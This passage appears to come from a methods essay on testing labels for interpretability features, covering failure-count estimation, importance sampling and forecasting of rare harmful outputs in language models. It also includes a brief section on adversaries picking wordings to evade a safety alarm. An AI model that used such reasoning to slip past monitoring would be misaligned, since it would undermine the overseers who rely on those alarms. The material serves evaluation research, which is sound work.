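Suppose two testers search separately for kinds of failure in the new "apology" feature, such as misses in code comments or false alarms on condolences. The first finds 12 kinds, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's kinds. If that is also the share of all kinds that the second tester found, the total *N* is

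$$N\approx\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Together the testers found 16 different kinds, so about 4 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a total of 25 is also plausible.

The calculation assumes that a kind on one tester's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second tester's list. This fails if some kinds are easier to find. Suppose there are really 40 kinds. Each tester has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. On average, each tester finds 12 kinds and they share 8.4, which gives an estimate of

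$$\frac{12\times 12}{8.4}\approx 17$$

The testers would conclude that they had found nearly everything, when about 24 kinds were still unseen.

This error is likely to be large when both testers are language models. They may have learned from much of the same text and so produce the same unusual apologies, and the estimate leaves out any kind that neither can produce. Pairing a language model with a person or a gradient-based search is better. But if the two methods search different kinds of text, such as code and letters, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

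The result also depends on what counts as one kind of failure. False alarms on "forgive" and "pardon" could be one kind or two. Someone who doesn't know which tester found which example should group the failures before anyone compares the lists.

### From a counterexample to a rate

Counterexamples don't show how common a failure is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Optimisation can also miss common failures by searching the wrong part of the input space.

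For a known kind of failure, the researcher can estimate how often it will occur by multiplying the feature's error rate on that kind of input by how common the input is. The first invented feature fired on 61 of 100 sentences that used "forgive" outside an apology. If one in 100,000 sentences in customer emails uses the word this way, the feature will produce about six of these false alarms per million sentences. Someone drawing sentences at random would need about 500,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

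Importance sampling applies the same idea to all inputs at once. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a text in the real population and *q*(*x*) its probability in an artificial one that contains many more failures. The researcher samples from *q* and gives each failure the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure at }x]\right]$$

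The indicator **1** equals 1 if the text causes a failure and 0 otherwise. The weights correct for deliberately oversampling failures, so the average is correct as long as *q* gives some probability to every text that could cause a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a language model choose a particular next token. They used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

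"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with a method that can estimate the probability of a rare token without finding any input that produces it. The second method records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With *n* inputs this gives *n*² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. Both methods were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

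To get these results, Wu and Hilton had to simplify the problem. They drew each input token independently, which produces strings of unrelated words, and studied only single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) observe in a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so gives an estimate of zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate instead, because the two parts of an activation aren't truly independent.

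Their own method divides a rare event into several more common ones. For a feature with activation *a* and threshold *τ*, the researcher would choose rising levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to *L*ₖ = *τ*, with *L*₀ low enough that every input exceeds it, and multiply the chances of getting from each level to the next:

$$\Pr(a\ge\tau)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr\left(a\ge L_i\mid a\ge L_{i-1}\right)$$

Six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance multiply to a one-in-a-million chance, and a sample of ordinary size can estimate each step. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than recombination for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as good for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be preferable for a safety alarm.

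Jones and colleagues worked with much larger models. For each prompt, they estimated the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer, which is usually above zero even if the model refuses every time a tester tries it. They converted this probability to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a set of 900 prompts and extended it to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

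The forecast assumes that the larger set comes from the same population as the small one. Jones and colleagues didn't test a change of population, and they note that people may adapt their prompts to the model.

A researcher could adapt the method to false alarms by fitting a line to the feature's highest activations on ordinary sentences without apologies, then extending it. But the rare failures may have a different cause from these activations. If the highest values in 1,000 sentences all come from condolences, the line does not show that "The bank will forgive the loan" activates the feature much more strongly.

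Newer work looks for ways to study rare outputs with less computation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal representations to identify partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shift their samples towards those answers. They report better estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large models. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use a billion labelled answers from a small model to compare methods for producing examples of rare behaviour. They still consider producing such examples accurately and with little computation an open problem.

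All of these studies measure events in a model's output. To test a label, a researcher also has to decide whether each text is an apology, and errors in that decision can be more common than the feature's failures. Suppose one sentence in 100 is an apology, the feature fires on all of them, and a language model acting as judge wrongly rejects one apology in 1,000. The judge's mistakes alone produce ten apparent false alarms per million sentences. No sampling method can measure a true rate of one false alarm per million sentences with that judge unless people check the apparent false alarms.

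### Inputs on which people disagree

Better judges can't always settle whether a concept applies to an input. Some readers take "I'm sorry you feel that way" as an apology, and others take it as a refusal to apologise. If half of the annotators call it an apology, adding more annotators will only measure the disagreement more precisely, and no test can count the feature's response to that sentence as right or wrong.

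The specification leaves disputed sentences out of the score, so a researcher should report how many there were and how much they could change it. Suppose 200 unusual sentences include 170 clear apologies and 30 disputed sentences. The feature fires on 160 of the clear apologies, a sensitivity of 94%, and on 12 of the disputed sentences. Sensitivity would be lowest, at 85% (160 of 188), if the label applied only to the 18 disputed sentences on which the feature doesn't fire. It would be highest, at 95% (172 of 182), if the label applied only to the 12 on which it does.

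The researcher can also write a rule, for example that an apology has to accept blame for something the speaker did. This settles many cases, but it narrows the label, and readers who see only the word "apology" won't know about the rule. The researcher can instead replace the yes-or-no label with a graded claim that the activation rises with the share of readers who judge a sentence to be an apology. Disputed sentences are then useful data, but the new claim needs its own test.

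Disputes are likely to become more common as inputs become stranger, which limits how strange the inputs in any scored test can be. Wan and Wang avoided disputes by keeping their text edits mild. They never changed question words, negations, numbers or words shorter than four letters. Two annotators then checked 300 edited questions and found that all were readable and had kept their meaning. The 3/*n* rule puts the share of such questions that are unclear below about 1%, and the more cautious formula Wan and Wang used gives a limit of 1.3%. But a test restricted to clear cases gives no evidence about texts strange enough that readers disagree about them.

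### Why the remaining risk may be small or large

Failures may cluster. A feature that misses one apology in a code comment will probably miss others, so one example can lead the researcher to a whole group. Wan and Wang's result with other models suggests that such groups are partly predictable.

Unlike many testers of ordinary products, researchers can also look inside the model and use gradients to guide a search. If the set of inputs is very small, they can test all of it. For example, DAFI's scan of Gemma 2's whole vocabulary tested every possible one-token change at one position in a template.

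Estimates based on activations might eventually work where search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function's results as random.

One reason for pessimism is how quickly the number of untested inputs grows. Two positions in the same template already allow about 65 billion pairs of tokens, and a text of 20 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁸ possibilities. Most of these are nonsense, but even the meaningful ones have no fixed limit, because people can always find new ways to apologise. Each attribute added to the list doubles the number of combinations, and nobody knows how many attributes are missing from it.

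Limits estimated by sampling also give much less assurance against someone who chooses the input. If 1% of a deceiver's possible wordings evade an alarm, trying 100 of them at random gives a 63% chance that at least one evades it. A deceiver who can see the alarm's response needs fewer attempts. Testers can't rely on search to find the weakness before a deceiver does, since in *ContextBench* search never recovered a password of two or three tokens.

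The optimistic view has better support for ordinary use. Failures that affect many emails appear in a sample, and those it misses are rare among such emails. The pessimistic view is more convincing when someone has a reason to defeat the feature, because they need only one untested weakness. Wu and Hilton suggest that researchers might connect the two cases by defining a population that gives every possible input some probability, then estimating the failure rate in it. That rate would have to be extremely low to offer protection, and current methods can't measure such low rates on realistic text.

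### A coverage statement for "apology"

A researcher who publishes a label for a new feature can attach a short statement of what the tests covered. It should specify the population of inputs that each number describes and list the kinds of input that nobody tested.

| Item | Coverage statement (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The feature fires on a sentence if, and only if, the writer or a quoted speaker apologises. The threshold and token rule are those in the specification. |
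| Population | English sentences of 10 to 25 tokens from customer emails |
| Random samples | No miss on 300 apologies, so the miss rate is below about 1%. No false alarm on 3,000 other sentences, so the false alarm rate is below about 0.1%. |
| Known cue | Fired on 97 of 100 apologies without "sorry" and on 4 of 100 other sentences with it |
| Combinations | All pairs of 20 listed attributes, in eight combinations with ten apologies each. Missed 9 of the 80, all in code comments. No systematic test of three or more attributes together. |
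| Search for failures | A person found 12 kinds and a language model found 10, with 6 in common. This suggests about 20 kinds in total, and probably more, because both find the easy ones. |
| Disputed cases | Annotators disagreed on 30 of 200 unusual sentences. Depending on how one classifies them, sensitivity on this set is between 85% and 95%. |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, longer texts, attributes missing from the list, and wording that somebody chose to evade the feature |
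| Suitable use | Counting apologies in customer emails |
| Unsuitable use | Code reviews, or an alarm that people have a reason to avoid |
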